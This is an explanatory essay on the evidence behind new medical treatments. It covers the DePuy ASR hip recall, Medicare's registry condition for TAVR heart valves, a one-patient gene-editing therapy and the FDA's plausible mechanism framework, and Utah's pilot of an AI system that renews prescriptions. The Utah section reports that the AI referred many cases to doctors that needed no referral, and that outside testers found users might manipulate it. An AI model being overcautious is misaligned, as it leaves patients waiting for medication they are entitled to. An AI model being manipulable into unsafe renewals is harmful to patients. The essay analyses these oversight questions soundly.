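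Stephen Graves, who ran the Australian registry, said that it had been reporting the problem to DePuy, the maker of the ASR hip implant, since 2007. DePuy withdrew the ASR XL from the Australian market in December 2009 but did not yet recall it elsewhere. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DePuy ASR 100 Acetabular Implant, 66 mm* (2010) records that the company notified American clinicians of new revision data on 5 March 2010. The letter warned of more failures than expected, especially in smaller patients and those with weak bones. In Britain, according to the timeline in *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants*, DePuy first advised surgeons on how to position the implant. It announced a worldwide recall on 26 August 2010, about three years after the first Australian report. Newspapers reported that about 93,000 people had received an ASR by then.

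DePuy Orthopaedics (2010) attributed the recall to new, unpublished British data, and maintained in its recall guide that these were out of line with what it had heard before. Some caution was defensible in 2007, because Australian surgeons had used the ASR XL only since 2004 and nobody had five-year results. But surgeons had plenty of other hips with good records, so suspending this one while more results came in would have done patients very little harm. The advice on positioning is also a weak defence. A hip that works well only when surgeons place it with unusual precision will fail more often in ordinary use, and registries measure how hips perform in ordinary use.

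Regulators were also slow. BioSpace's *Australian Regulators Criticized for Waiting Three Years to Recall DePuy* reports a newspaper's estimate that about 5,000 Australians received the hip after the country's regulator first had solid evidence against it. That seems too high, since the registry recorded only 4,406 uses of the ASR XL from 2004 to 2009, although that count excludes the resurfacing version. At the rates in the table, those 4,406 uses would lead to about 260 more revisions within five years than the same number of other conventional hips.

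Surgeons can respond to registry data without waiting for a recall. In the British data, the risk was highest in women and with balls under 50 millimetres (Healio, 2010). *Metal-on-Metal Hip Arthroplasty*, a review of the harm that metal debris causes, reports that surgeons in Australia sharply reduced hip resurfacing in women from 2007, and that by 2013 women accounted for only 1% of these operations.

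### Paying for heart valves in return for data

In severe aortic stenosis, the valve through which blood leaves the heart becomes dangerously narrow. Surgeons used to replace it by opening the chest. In transcatheter aortic valve replacement (TAVR), doctors thread a folded valve through an artery, usually from the groin, and open it inside the old one. The FDA first approved TAVR in 2011, for patients too ill for surgery.

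Most of these patients are old, so in the United States their insurer is usually Medicare, the government programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. In May 2012 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, agreed to pay for TAVR through "coverage with evidence development". Under this arrangement, Medicare pays for a promising treatment on condition that hospitals help collect the missing data.

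CMS's *National Coverage Analysis (NCA) Proposed Decision Memo* sets out the terms. Hospitals had to take part in a national, audited registry that enrolled patients consecutively, so that nobody could enter only the successes. It had to accept every manufacturer's valves and follow each patient for at least a year. It also had to record seven outcomes:

- death from any cause
- stroke
- transient ischaemic attack, a brief stroke-like episode
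- major damage to blood vessels
- acute kidney injury
- another procedure on the valve
- quality of life

CMS wanted to know whether patients in ordinary hospitals did as well as those in the original trials, and how well the valves lasted beyond five years. One year of follow-up was too short to assess durability, so the agency allowed analysts to add Medicare's payment records.

The rule also set volume minimums. A hospital could start a TAVR programme only if its surgeons had replaced at least 50 aortic valves in the previous year. Once running, the programme had to perform at least 20 TAVRs a year, or 40 over two years. Keyhole gallbladder surgery had shown how dangerous a surgeon's first cases could be, and the minimums limited TAVR to teams that already knew the disease and would get regular practice.

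These conditions were effective because a hospital that ignored Medicare's rule risked losing payment for an expensive procedure. IDEAL recommends that surgeons register their patients, but it cannot require them to.

The Society of Thoracic Surgeons and the American College of Cardiology own the registry that CMS approved. *STS-ACC TVT Registry of Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement* (Carroll, Mack and colleagues, 2020) reports that the registry recorded 276,316 TAVR patients between 2011 and 2019. Over those years, the 30-day death rate fell from 7.2% to 2.5%.

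Much of that fall probably reflects a change in the patients. The first patients were too ill for surgery, but by 2019 the FDA had extended its approval to people at lower risk (Global Coalition on Aging, *Modernizing Medicare Coverage Expanding TAVR Access*, 2025). Healthier people would have survived more often even with the old valves and inexperienced doctors. Better equipment and practice presumably helped too, but we can't tell how much from the overall death rate. Strokes fell only slightly, from 2.75% to 2.3%, and the share of patients who needed a pacemaker stayed at about 11%.

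Researchers also use registry data to work out who is most at risk. Walter's *Strokes after TAVR remain a problem* describes a 2026 analysis that linked strokes in hospital to earlier strokes, poor kidney function, routes other than the groin artery, and self-expanding valves. This link does not prove that self-expanding valves cause strokes, because doctors may choose them for patients already at higher risk. Researchers would need a randomised trial to find out whether the valves are the cause.

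Medicare's rule also helped trials, because it allowed payment for unapproved uses of TAVR within an approved study. CMS's *Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement* lists more than 40 studies. One of them, EARLY TAVR, compared immediate treatment with watchful waiting in 901 people who had severe stenosis but no symptoms. Those treated immediately did better, and in April 2025 the FDA approved a valve for such patients.

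### When should the condition end?

Conditions that make sense for a new procedure can become obstacles once it is routine. Three Californian doctors asked Medicare to reconsider its volume minimums, which they said shut out smaller hospitals, according to Citeline's *CMS Is Taking Another Look At Its TAVR Coverage Rules*. Medicare's advisers generally favoured keeping minimums when they met in July 2018. In 2019 the agency made the requirements more flexible but kept the data condition. Edwards Lifesciences, the leading maker of the valves, later asked it to drop that condition, and MedTech Dive reported that the company considered the rules outdated barriers to care. The Alliance for Aging Research's *Public Comment on Proposed National Coverage Determination for Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement* (2026) made the same request.

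Restricting access can lead to deaths. In one large American study that Medicare cited, about 45% of patients with untreated severe stenosis died within four years. A rule that closes the nearest programme may leave patients who cannot travel to a large hospital without treatment.

On the other side, the Society of Thoracic Surgeons (2026) argued that doctors still know too little about long-term outcomes, including how long the valves last and how often patients need another procedure. These questions matter more now that TAVR has spread to healthier people, who are more likely to outlive their valves. Both sides have something to gain. Edwards sells more valves if more hospitals can implant them, and the surgeons' society is one of the two bodies that run the registry.

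Doctors who perform transcatheter aortic valve replacement (TAVR) seem more willing to record patients in a registry than to have payment depend on new evidence. In a survey by SCAI, a society of heart specialists, 68% of the 267 respondents wanted to keep registry reporting, while 59% opposed making payment for new uses conditional on such evidence, according to SCAI's *An Update on the TAVR National Coverage Determination Review*.

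In June 2026 Medicare proposed to end the data condition for patients with symptoms and to abolish the volume minimums for hospitals. The proposal did not explicitly require anyone to take part in a registry (American College of Cardiology, *CMS Proposes Updates to TAVR National Coverage Determination*, 2026). In joint comments, SCAI (2026) and two other heart societies asked Medicare to keep registry participation mandatory and to retain the data condition for newly approved valves, which have no long record of their own.

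Medicare's final decision in September 2026 ended the data condition for patients with symptoms and extended coverage to those without symptoms, for whom the data condition still applies, according to Zenopa's *CMS Extends TAVR Medicare Coverage in Win for Edwards* (2026). The FDA had approved TAVR for patients without symptoms only 17 months before the decision, so Money Talks News' *Medicare Just Reversed a 14-Year Rule That Made Heart Patients Wait* (2026) overstates the delay when it presents the change as the end of a 14-year wait for them.

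For patients with symptoms, though, 14 years looks too long. By 2019 the registry held more than a quarter of a million records, and little doubt remained about the case for paying. The 2012 rule listed the questions to be answered with the data but set no date or result that would end the condition. Agreeing on one at the start would have made the later dispute easier to settle. The requirements also don't all need to end at the same time. Volume minimums can force a hospital to close its programme, whereas registry entry mainly takes staff time and remains useful for as long as anyone wants to know whether the valves wear out.

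### What a registry depends on

Comparison is hardest for first-of-kind treatments, which need it most. The ASR hip stood out because surgeons were using many other hips, but the first TAVR valves had no similar products for comparison. Open surgery was the obvious alternative, but surgeons had judged the first TAVR patients too ill for it. Analysts therefore need detailed records of how ill each patient was before treatment, and even then a randomised trial gives a more reliable answer.

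The outcome also has to capture the harm. Scans have found abnormal masses of tissue in 27% to 32% of people with metal-on-metal hips who had no symptoms. A revision rate includes these patients only if a surgeon operates, and researchers disagree about how many of the masses will grow enough to need surgery. Even when the outcome is clear, the rate can depend on how analysts calculate it. *Survival and revision causes of hip resurfacing arthroplasty*, a Danish study, points out that the British registry's method may overstate revisions because it does not fully account for patients who die before their hip can fail.

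Some harms appear only after most registries' standard follow-up has ended. In *Seventeen-year outcomes for a contemporary total hip resurfacing prosthesis in Australia*, Wilson, Lorimer and colleagues followed another metal-on-metal hip and found that 94% of the implants were still in place after 17 years. Problems related to the metal remained a risk, particularly after the eighth year, so a five-year comparison would have missed most of it.

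Somebody must also have the authority and the duty to act on the results. The Australian registry's staff could publish a revision rate and warn DePuy, but others had to decide whether to stop selling the hip. A stopping rule might have shortened the delay. For example, regulators could automatically suspend a product once its revision rate is clearly double that of similar hips, and leave the maker to argue for its return.

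A registry detects harm only after patients have been exposed to it, so even a prompt suspension would have come too late for those whose implant failures revealed the problem. Implants also continue to expose patients after sales stop. A patient can stop taking a drug, but removing a hip implant requires another operation. In 2010 DePuy advised everyone with an ASR to see their surgeon and recommended yearly checks, even for people who felt well.

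## A gene-editing treatment made for one child

In February 2025, doctors in Philadelphia gave a baby called KJ Muldoon a gene-editing treatment they had designed for one mutation in his DNA. It may never suit anyone else, so there may never be other patients to pool in a registry. The doctors had no earlier patients to learn from, so they relied on tests in cells and animals and on experience with related products. The FDA has since proposed approving families of such treatments on similar evidence.

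### Correcting one letter of DNA

KJ had a severe deficiency of carbamoyl phosphate synthetase 1 (CPS1), a liver enzyme that helps turn ammonia into urea. The body makes ammonia when it breaks down protein, and too much of it damages the brain. About half of babies with the severe form die in early infancy. Doctors restrict the baby's protein and prescribe nitrogen scavengers, drugs that remove excess nitrogen by another route. A liver transplant can replace the missing enzyme, but an ammonia crisis during the wait may cause permanent harm.

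KJ inherited a faulty copy of the CPS1 gene from each parent. In one copy, a single wrong letter acted as a stop signal, so his cells built only a fragment of the enzyme from it. People with one working copy are healthy, so repairing one copy in enough liver cells might be sufficient.

First-generation CRISPR gene editing cuts both strands of the DNA. The cell often adds or loses letters when it rejoins them, which is useful for switching a gene off but not for repairing it. A base editor avoids the double cut, as *A hit for base editing* explains. It joins a modified version of Cas9, the CRISPR cutting protein, to an enzyme that alters DNA letters. A short guide RNA leads the pair to a matching stretch of DNA, where the enzyme converts the letter A into a chemical that the cell reads as G. The Cas9 part nicks the opposite strand, which makes the cell more likely to rewrite that strand to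 match. In KJ's liver, this edit was meant to remove the stop signal.

The team packed the guide and RNA instructions for making the editor into lipid nanoparticles, which are tiny fatty particles that liver cells absorb from the blood. The RNA soon breaks down, but the edit is permanent.

### Six months of testing and three doses

Musunuru and colleagues described the case in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2025. They began work soon after the diagnosis and had a treatment ready in about six months. They compared editors and guides in human cells carrying KJ's mutation, then showed that their choice could correct the mutation in the livers of engineered mice. They also tested the treatment's safety in monkeys. Monkeys don't have KJ's mutation, so these tests could show whether the particles and the editor were toxic but not whether the repair would work. The team used human cells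 to look for edits in the wrong place, because monkey DNA differs from ours and would be a poor guide. The FDA authorised the treatment within about a week of the application.

KJ received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight at about seven months old, and 0.3 roughly three weeks later. The hospitals announced the case after a third dose in April, in Penn Medicine's *World's first patient treated with personalized CRISPR gene editing therapy* (2025).

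The low first dose was a sensible precaution against a reaction to the particles, which would probably have appeared within days. The doctors could then have withheld the next dose, as in a drug trial's dose escalation. The low dose offered much less protection against an unintended edit that might cause cancer years later. Three weeks is far too short to detect such a cancer, and stopping treatment would not reverse the edit.

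In the seven weeks after the first infusion, KJ tolerated more protein and his doctors halved his dose of nitrogen-scavenger medication, according to *In Vivo Base Editing for Neonatal Inborn Errors of Metabolism*, a 2026 review. He also recovered from several viral illnesses and had no serious adverse events. He went home that June.

### What one patient can show

One patient's outcome is very weak evidence of how safe the treatment would be for others. With *n* = 1, the equation behind the rule of three becomes 1 − *p* = 0.05, so the true rate of serious harm could be as high as 95%.

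KJ's survival is also weak evidence that the treatment worked, since half of such babies survive early infancy and he had already lived for seven months before the first dose. The changes in his diet and medicine are more persuasive, though his doctors chose both and knew he had been treated. Growth could also account for a little of the change, because a growing baby builds some of the protein he eats into new tissue. The best evidence is that KJ coped with illnesses on less medicine than before, even though a sick child breaks down his own muscle, which releases ammonia.

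KJ's doctors didn't biopsy his liver because they considered it too risky, so nobody knows what share of his liver cells the editor repaired, or whether it made unintended edits in them. The review calls the case "a single-patient experience rather than evidence of generalizable efficacy", which seems right as a judgment about whether the treatment would help other children. But it probably helped KJ, because a gene with a stop signal in it does not repair itself across the liver, and he improved in the way the repair should have made him improve.

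### The plausible mechanism pathway

*FDA's New Plausible Mechanism Pathway* (Prasad and Makary, 2025) used KJ's case to illustrate a general proposal. At the time, Prasad ran the FDA centre that regulates gene therapies and Makary ran the agency. Pharmaceutical Executive (2025) quotes their example of a disease with 150 mutations, which might need 150 different therapies. No company could run a conventional set of trials for each therapy, and most of the mutations would have too few patients for such trials.

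A draft guideline followed in February 2026. It drops the word "pathway", and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) stresses that the legal standard has not changed. A company must still provide substantial evidence that its treatment works. FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026) describes how to do so with very few patients, and lists five elements:

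- a specific genetic, cellular or molecular abnormality with a clear connection to the disease
- a therapy that targets the abnormality or the process through which it causes harm
- a well-characterised natural history, meaning the course the disease takes without treatment
- confirmation that the therapy reached and changed its target
- an improvement in the patient's health or in the course of the disease

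The usual trial phases largely merge into one, because the FDA expects the first-in-human study to supply most of the evidence for approval. The company must explain why it cannot run a randomised trial, and should set its outcome measures in advance. It should also start recording each patient's condition as soon as it identifies the patient, while the laboratory work is still under way, because it would otherwise have no reliable baseline to compare with the results after treatment.

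The FDA is willing to compare patients with their own condition before treatment if the effect is dramatic, quick and unlikely to have happened without the treatment. For slower diseases, it wants detailed records of untreated patients. KJ's case would meet most of these requirements, but without a liver sample, his doctors could confirm the edit only indirectly, through its effects on his body.

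The first dose should be large enough to have an effect, because these patients, unlike healthy volunteers, need it to work. The FDA also suggests stopping rules for each patient that leave some room for the doctor's judgement. For example, if a disease is rapidly fatal and the treatment is helping, it may be reasonable to continue despite a serious but manageable liver injury. This flexibility is humane, but it leaves the decision to a doctor who badly wants the treatment to succeed.

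### Borrowing evidence from sister products

A base editor is modular, so a company may be able to treat another mutation in the same gene by changing only the guide and keeping the particle and the editor. How much of the first product's record should then count as evidence about the second?

The FDA answered this in two more drafts. The first, in June 2026, covers knowledge from a company's own products and from published research. The second, in October, would allow many versions of a treatment under one licence. According to MichBio's *FDA Proposes a Path for Personalized Gene Editing*, the company would define an "Individualized Feature Space", which sets out which parts may vary and how far. A new version within those limits would count as a manufacturing change, not a new product. Every version would have to treat the same single-gene disease and aim for the same kind of repair. The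 company would need FDA approval before widening the limits, and a fundamental change might need a new licence.

| Part of the evidence | What a company may reuse | What each new version still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery particle | Data on its safety and where it goes in the body | Data supporting the dose |
| Guide RNA | Sequencing methods and ways of analysing the results | Tests of editing at the target and elsewhere |
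| Manufacturing | Validation of the same process at the same site | A potency test adapted to the mutation |
| Clinical results | Results in patients with other mutations in the gene | Laboratory proof of editing, but not necessarily a new trial |

The entry on particles is based on *Gene Editing for Human Therapies Just Got a Shortcut*, an account of the June draft by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. *You Can't Call It Cheatin'*, an account by another law firm, AGG, reports that companies may use the same data on off-target edits (edits in the wrong place) for more than one product only if the products have the same guide, editor and cell type.

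Simple arithmetic shows why the guide needs its own tests. A typical guide matches 20 letters of DNA. There are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, sequences of that length, and a human genome has about 6 billion places where one could begin, counting both strands. A second perfect match is therefore unlikely. But Cas9 tolerates some mismatches, and about 32,600 sequences differ from a given guide by three letters or fewer. In a random genome, that gives

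6 billion × 32,600 / 1.1 trillion ≈ 180 near matches.

Cas9 also needs two particular letters beside its target. One site in 16 has them, which leaves about 11 candidates. The number varies widely from guide to guide because real genomes contain many repeated stretches. A new guide has its own near matches, so a clean result for the old guide provides little evidence about them.

Borrowing evidence is reasonable when the shared parts cause the risk and researchers understand what the changed part does. Inflammation caused by the particle meets these conditions fairly well. BIA 10-2474, the drug in the Rennes trial, did not meet them, because the harm probably did not come from the target it shared with earlier drugs. The ASR hip's resemblance to earlier devices was also a poor guide to its risks.

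Parts of a gene editor can also affect one another. If a new guide works less efficiently, the child may need a higher dose, which would contain more of the particle than any earlier patient received. The old safety record would not cover that dose, which is presumably why the FDA wants data to support the dose of every version.

Suppose 150 children each receive a different guide in the same particle, and none is harmed. All 150 received the particle, so by the rule of three the ceiling on its risk is 2%. The ceiling for any particular guide is still 95%, because only one child received it. But the next child will receive a new guide chosen by the same methods. If the first 150 are a fair sample of the guides and patients those methods let through, the 2% ceiling covers the next child's total risk, including the risk from the guide. The pooled record is therefore much more useful than 150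 separate cases, though it would be misleading if the new guide or patient were unusual, or if the harm took longer to appear than the doctors had been watching.

### Off-target edits and missing controls

Laboratory tests can miss a rare unintended edit. A baby's liver contains billions of cells, so an error in one cell in 10,000 would affect hundreds of thousands of them. People's DNA also varies, and one person may have an exact match to the editor's target sequence at a site where most people have only a close match. According to Goodwin's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Safety Testing for Gene Editing Therapies* (2026), the FDA's April draft guidance covers human genetic variation and damage to whole chromosomes as well as ordinary off-target edits. Companies largely supported the draft, but RAPS's *Industry wants more clarity on NGS for assessing gene therapy safety* reports that they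 asked for clearer instructions, including on how to choose the suspect sites to check.

Most off-target edits probably do no harm, since much of the genome has no known function in liver cells. A small and uncertain cancer risk is easy to accept for a baby with a disease that kills half of those who have it, but would be harder to accept for someone with a mild disease or a good existing treatment.

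The lack of a control group is a more general problem. ISPE (2026), a society of researchers who study the effects of medicines in large populations, asked the FDA to specify contemporary natural-history data, which show how patients fare without the new treatment. Care for rare diseases improves over time, so a new treatment may look good against patients from 20 years ago even if it does nothing. The comparison should also start at the same age. A child treated at seven months should be compared with untreated children who survived to seven months, not with all newborns who have the disease.

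Publication can also mislead if only the successes reach a journal. The FDA encourages companies to share data and to consider asking patients for permission, but the February draft does not require a common registry. That seems a serious omission when each treatment may have only one or two patients.

A plausible mechanism is also a weak predictor of success by itself. Most drugs that enter human trials have one, and most of those still fail. The FDA responds to this concern by requiring that patients improve before it approves the first version. But for versions added later, the evidence of improvement may come entirely from patients with other mutations. The case for relying on those patients is strong if each version restores exactly the same normal gene, and weaker if some versions repair too few cells to help.

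### Follow-up that may not happen

The FDA accepts that it will have little safety data when it approves these products, and plans to get more afterwards. According to Mondaq's *FDA Leadership Outlines Plausible Mechanism Pathway for Bespoke Therapies*, Prasad and Makary want companies to track whether the benefit lasts, off-target effects, and children's growth and development. The February draft is less firm, stating that the agency "will likely" require further safety studies or accept a company's commitment to do them, and "may" require long-term follow-up of gene-editing patients.

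Companies have often been slow to finish studies they promised in return for early approval, and in 2022 Congress strengthened the FDA's powers over these companies. The agency now generally intends to require that the confirming study be under way before it grants accelerated approval, which rests on early signs of benefit. It can also withdraw a product quickly if the company neglects the study.

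But withdrawal is a poor threat here. It would take the treatment away from future patients and do nothing for children whose DNA the company has already edited. A small company with a handful of customers might also just close. Medicare had more influence with heart valves because hospitals wanted to be paid for the next operation. Insurers could similarly hold back part of the price of a gene-editing treatment until the follow-up data arrive, or regulators could require companies to set aside money for follow-up before the first sale.

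Some critics worry most about how widely the framework will be used. In *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), a comment to the FDA published by Penn LDI, Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe of the University of Pennsylvania support it for mutations found in one or a few people. But they note that Prasad and Makary's article also offered it for common diseases, and that a senior FDA official later said the agency would not limit it to very rare ones. They fear that this could lower the standard of evidence for other drugs. Their objection is convincing wherever a randomised trial is possible. KJ's doctors had only one patient to treat, but a company with thousands of potential patients can test whether its treatment works before selling it.

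## An AI system that renews prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026 Utah announced that an AI system would start renewing prescriptions for people with long-term illnesses. Doctors would check every renewal at first, and fewer as the pilot went on. The task has a long record because doctors renew prescriptions all the time, but nobody had a record of software making the decision alone.

Doctronic, the company that built the system, had little direct evidence of how well it would renew prescriptions. Its proposal cited a study, co-written by both of the company's founders, that compared the system with doctors in 500 remote urgent-care consultations. The system's first-choice diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. But diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from judging whether a blood-pressure drug still suits someone who has taken it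 for years.

State and federal laws technically don't let AI handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press (*Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026). In 2024, Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can temporarily waive state rules so companies can test AI. The office cannot waive federal law, so the pilot also depends on the FDA, which has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026) examines the FDA's role.

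### What the system may do

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not prescribe a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

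The agreement lists 192 permitted medicines, ranging from vitamins and hay fever tablets to antidepressants, contraceptives, diabetes drugs and anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots. Doctronic left out injections and short courses of antibiotics. Utah-licensed doctors and pharmacists persuaded the state to drop several riskier drugs before launch.

An outside service first verifies the patient's identity, which also stops people from opening several accounts to collect extra pills. The patient then photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the system checks that the name matches and reads the drug and dose. Next it checks Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If the records show a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.

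The system then asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether the patient has had side effects, new illnesses or new allergies. It also asks about other medicines and any blood tests the patient should have had. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves the renewal. It must pass the case to a doctor if the answers conflict, fall outside the guidelines or suggest that the drug is causing harm. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

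### Three phases with no pass marks

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | Measures added in this phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy | Share of requests the system approves; agreement with doctors; successful transmission to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | How often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor |
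| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards | Patient satisfaction; time taken |

Press accounts describe the phases differently. A spokesperson for Utah's Department of Commerce told a reporter that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. With nine classes on the list, that would mean 2,250 reviews. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors will check only 10% of cases in phase two. The signed agreement is the better guide to what the parties promised, although the state can amend the plan in writing.

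The agreement calls the measures in the table benchmarks, but none of them has a numerical pass mark. It doesn't specify whether phase two could begin if doctors agreed with the system 80% of the time, or 99%. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving on, but it also gives no figure. The only fixed numbers are the patient counts, which a dangerous system would also reach.

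None of the benchmarks measures injuries. Some measure convenience, and a high approval rate could reflect efficiency or carelessness. The agreement sets no waiting period between phases. In the pig-kidney trial EXPAND, surgeons must wait 12 weeks after the first transplant, but Doctronic's phase two could begin while its 250th patient still has most of a 90-day supply left.

Doctronic must send the state a monthly report with the number of requests the system accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed with it, and a random sample of cases. It must also report complaints and any harm to a patient's health it learns of, though the agreement sets no deadline for this. A final report is due within 30 days of the end of the pilot.

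Either side may end the agreement at any time, for any reason, and Doctronic would then lose its protection from the state's licensing rules. Utah's officials can therefore stop the deployment, an authority that the Australian hip registry's staff lacked. But the officials have no stopping rule, so they would have to decide how much harm was too much after it had happened, while the company and its customers waited.

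### What 250 and 1,250 patients can show

If none of the first 250 patients were harmed, the rule of three would put the highest plausible rate of harm at 1.2%. If none of the first 1,250 were harmed, that rate would fall to 0.24%. If the system then served 100,000 people, up to 240 of them could still plausibly be harmed.

Those ceilings make the software look better tested than it would be. In phase one a doctor approves each renewal before the patient gets the drug, so a clean record reflects the doctor and the software together. Only the 1,000 patients in phase two can receive a renewal that no doctor has seen. In the pilot's first months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the rest to a doctor. At that rate about 720 of the 1,000 would receive an unchecked renewal. If none of those renewals caused harm, the ceiling would be 0.42%.

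Doctors' reviews can reveal more than a count of injuries, because a reviewer can spot a dangerous renewal even if it would not have harmed the patient. But the first two phases would include an average of only six or seven patients per drug, and six or seven clean cases leave a ceiling of more than a third on the rate of dangerous renewals. Popular drugs will have many more cases, and some drugs may have none. As with the gene-editing guides, the pooled record helps predict the outcome for the next typical patient but is nearly useless for an unusual drug.

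The patients' risks are also correlated. A doctor who misunderstands a drug interaction endangers their own patients, but the same mistake in the software would affect everyone who takes the two drugs together.

Phase three is poor at catching rare errors. Suppose the system handles 10,000 renewals a month and makes a serious error in 1 out of 1,000. Doctors who review a random 5% of renewals would have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of that month's ten errors. If they reviewed 10%, the chance would be 65%. They would probably find the problem within a few months, but their sample would miss most of the affected patients.

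### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The table converts the percentages reported by Fierce Healthcare into numbers per 1,000 requests.

| What happened | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| System recommended renewal, and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
| System recommended renewal, the first doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor approved | 43 |
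| System recommended renewal, and neither doctor approved | 22 |
| System passed the case to a doctor, who agreed that it should have | 193 |
| System passed the case to a doctor, who thought it overly cautious | 87 |

The first doctor agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations to renew. That doctor did not approve the rest because they wanted something more, such as a confirming laboratory result, according to TechTarget. At least one of the two doctors approved renewal in 97% of the cases.

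The 91% is the more useful number because second doctors looked only at cases the first had not approved, so their reviews could raise the approval rate but not lower it. If they had also reviewed the approved cases and objected to one in 20, about 86% of all cases would have had two approvals. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, goes further, stating that doctors agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. That may be true, but testing it properly would require two doctors to judge the same cases independently, including the easy ones.

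The sample was small, and Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing. They also judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If a patient had developed kidney disease and it never came up in the conversation, the reviewer would probably miss it too. At a May meeting of the Utah Medical Board, its chair, Alan Smith, raised the problem of patients leaving things out of their history (Utah Medical Board, 2026, minutes). A human doctor faces the same problem, but often has the patient's records.

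About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a public page about the pilot, adds that Doctronic rated the risk in every disagreement between the system and a doctor as "minor-to-moderate" or lower. Outside testers found that people who tried to manipulate the system might succeed, but the state judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

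Nobody reported a serious incident, which is reassuring, but someone would have to connect an injury with the renewal before reporting it. Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell their regular doctors about a renewal, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). The company does update Surescripts, where doctors can find the renewal, but a doctor who doesn't check there might treat a side effect without learning that an AI system had renewed the drug.

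Overly cautious referrals made up 31% of the cases the system passed to a doctor. The state saw caution as a good sign in a new system, but a patient who is waiting for a doctor may run out of pills. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would be a reasonable response to the data, but the tuned system would be less cautious than the one the doctors had checked. The same problem arises when surgeons keep modifying a new operation. None of the agreement's three phases restarts the patient count when the software changes.

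### The medical board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. In their letter, they argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical decision about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Patients who keep renewing without that assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The members also complained that they learned of the agreement only after the system was live.

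The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied that a doctor was approving every renewal, that medical specialists had vetted the plan, and that it could modify or cancel the pilot if safety benchmarks were not met. It also reminded the board that the board's role is to advise the department, and that it may issue such letters only through public meetings. At its public meeting in May, the board voted unanimously to ratify the letter. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, supported the call for suspension.

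The state had the stronger argument about suspension. Because a doctor approved each renewal in phase one, patients faced little more risk than they would at a busy clinic, and suspending the program would have ended data collection. But this argument covers only phase one, and the board's medical objection applies mainly to what follows. The complaint about consultation is also well founded, since benchmark results were to be shared with the board under the agreement.

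The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in adult medicine, argued in a June letter to the board that agreement rates do not by themselves show that the system is safe to use alone. It wanted to know whether the system misses important problems, contributes to medication errors, or works worse for some groups of patients. It also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily, which could inflate the agreement rate if doctors see the system's answer before they form their own.

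This argument seems right. Suppose a doctor agrees with one system in 99 of 100 cases, but in the other case the system renews an anticoagulant for a patient who is bleeding internally. The doctor agrees with a second system in only 91 of 100 cases, but every disagreement is about whether to wait for a routine blood test. The second system is much safer despite its lower agreement rate. Reviewers would have to grade each disagreement by how badly it could have hurt the patient, which Doctronic has begun to do, and someone outside the company would have to check the grades.

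The College also argues that the reviewers' requests for more information show that doctors must stay involved. This is less convincing, because in most of those cases a second doctor saw no need for more information. The College also wants independent evidence from varied, real-world settings before the system works alone. Phase one could provide much of that evidence if outside doctors reviewed the cases and the patients were varied enough. But the only way to learn how patients fare when no doctor reviews their renewals first is to let some renewals go through without that review.

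### Michelle Mello's analysis

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, saw both promise and gaps in the pilot. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, published in March 2026, credits the doctors' reviews, the referral rules and the limits on using patients' data. It criticises the thin evidence before launch and the lack of plans for independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's own results. It also notes that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system.

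Mello also worries that patients could miss check-ups. When a prescription runs out, a doctor can ask the patient to come in, and may find high blood pressure or an overdue cancer screening that has nothing to do with the drug. An AI system could make every renewal correctly and still leave patients worse off if they stopped seeing a doctor. None of the pilot's benchmarks would detect this. The agreement limits how many times patients can renew each drug before they see a clinician, in person or remotely, but it doesn't give the number.

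Liability is unsettled. The agreement preserves an injured patient's right to sue, and Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy covering its AI. But courts have hardly begun to consider such claims, Mello explained in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. Mello considered most of the drugs on the list low-risk and worried more about how quickly one approval leads to others. The state has since listed Mello as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group.

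### What the state changed

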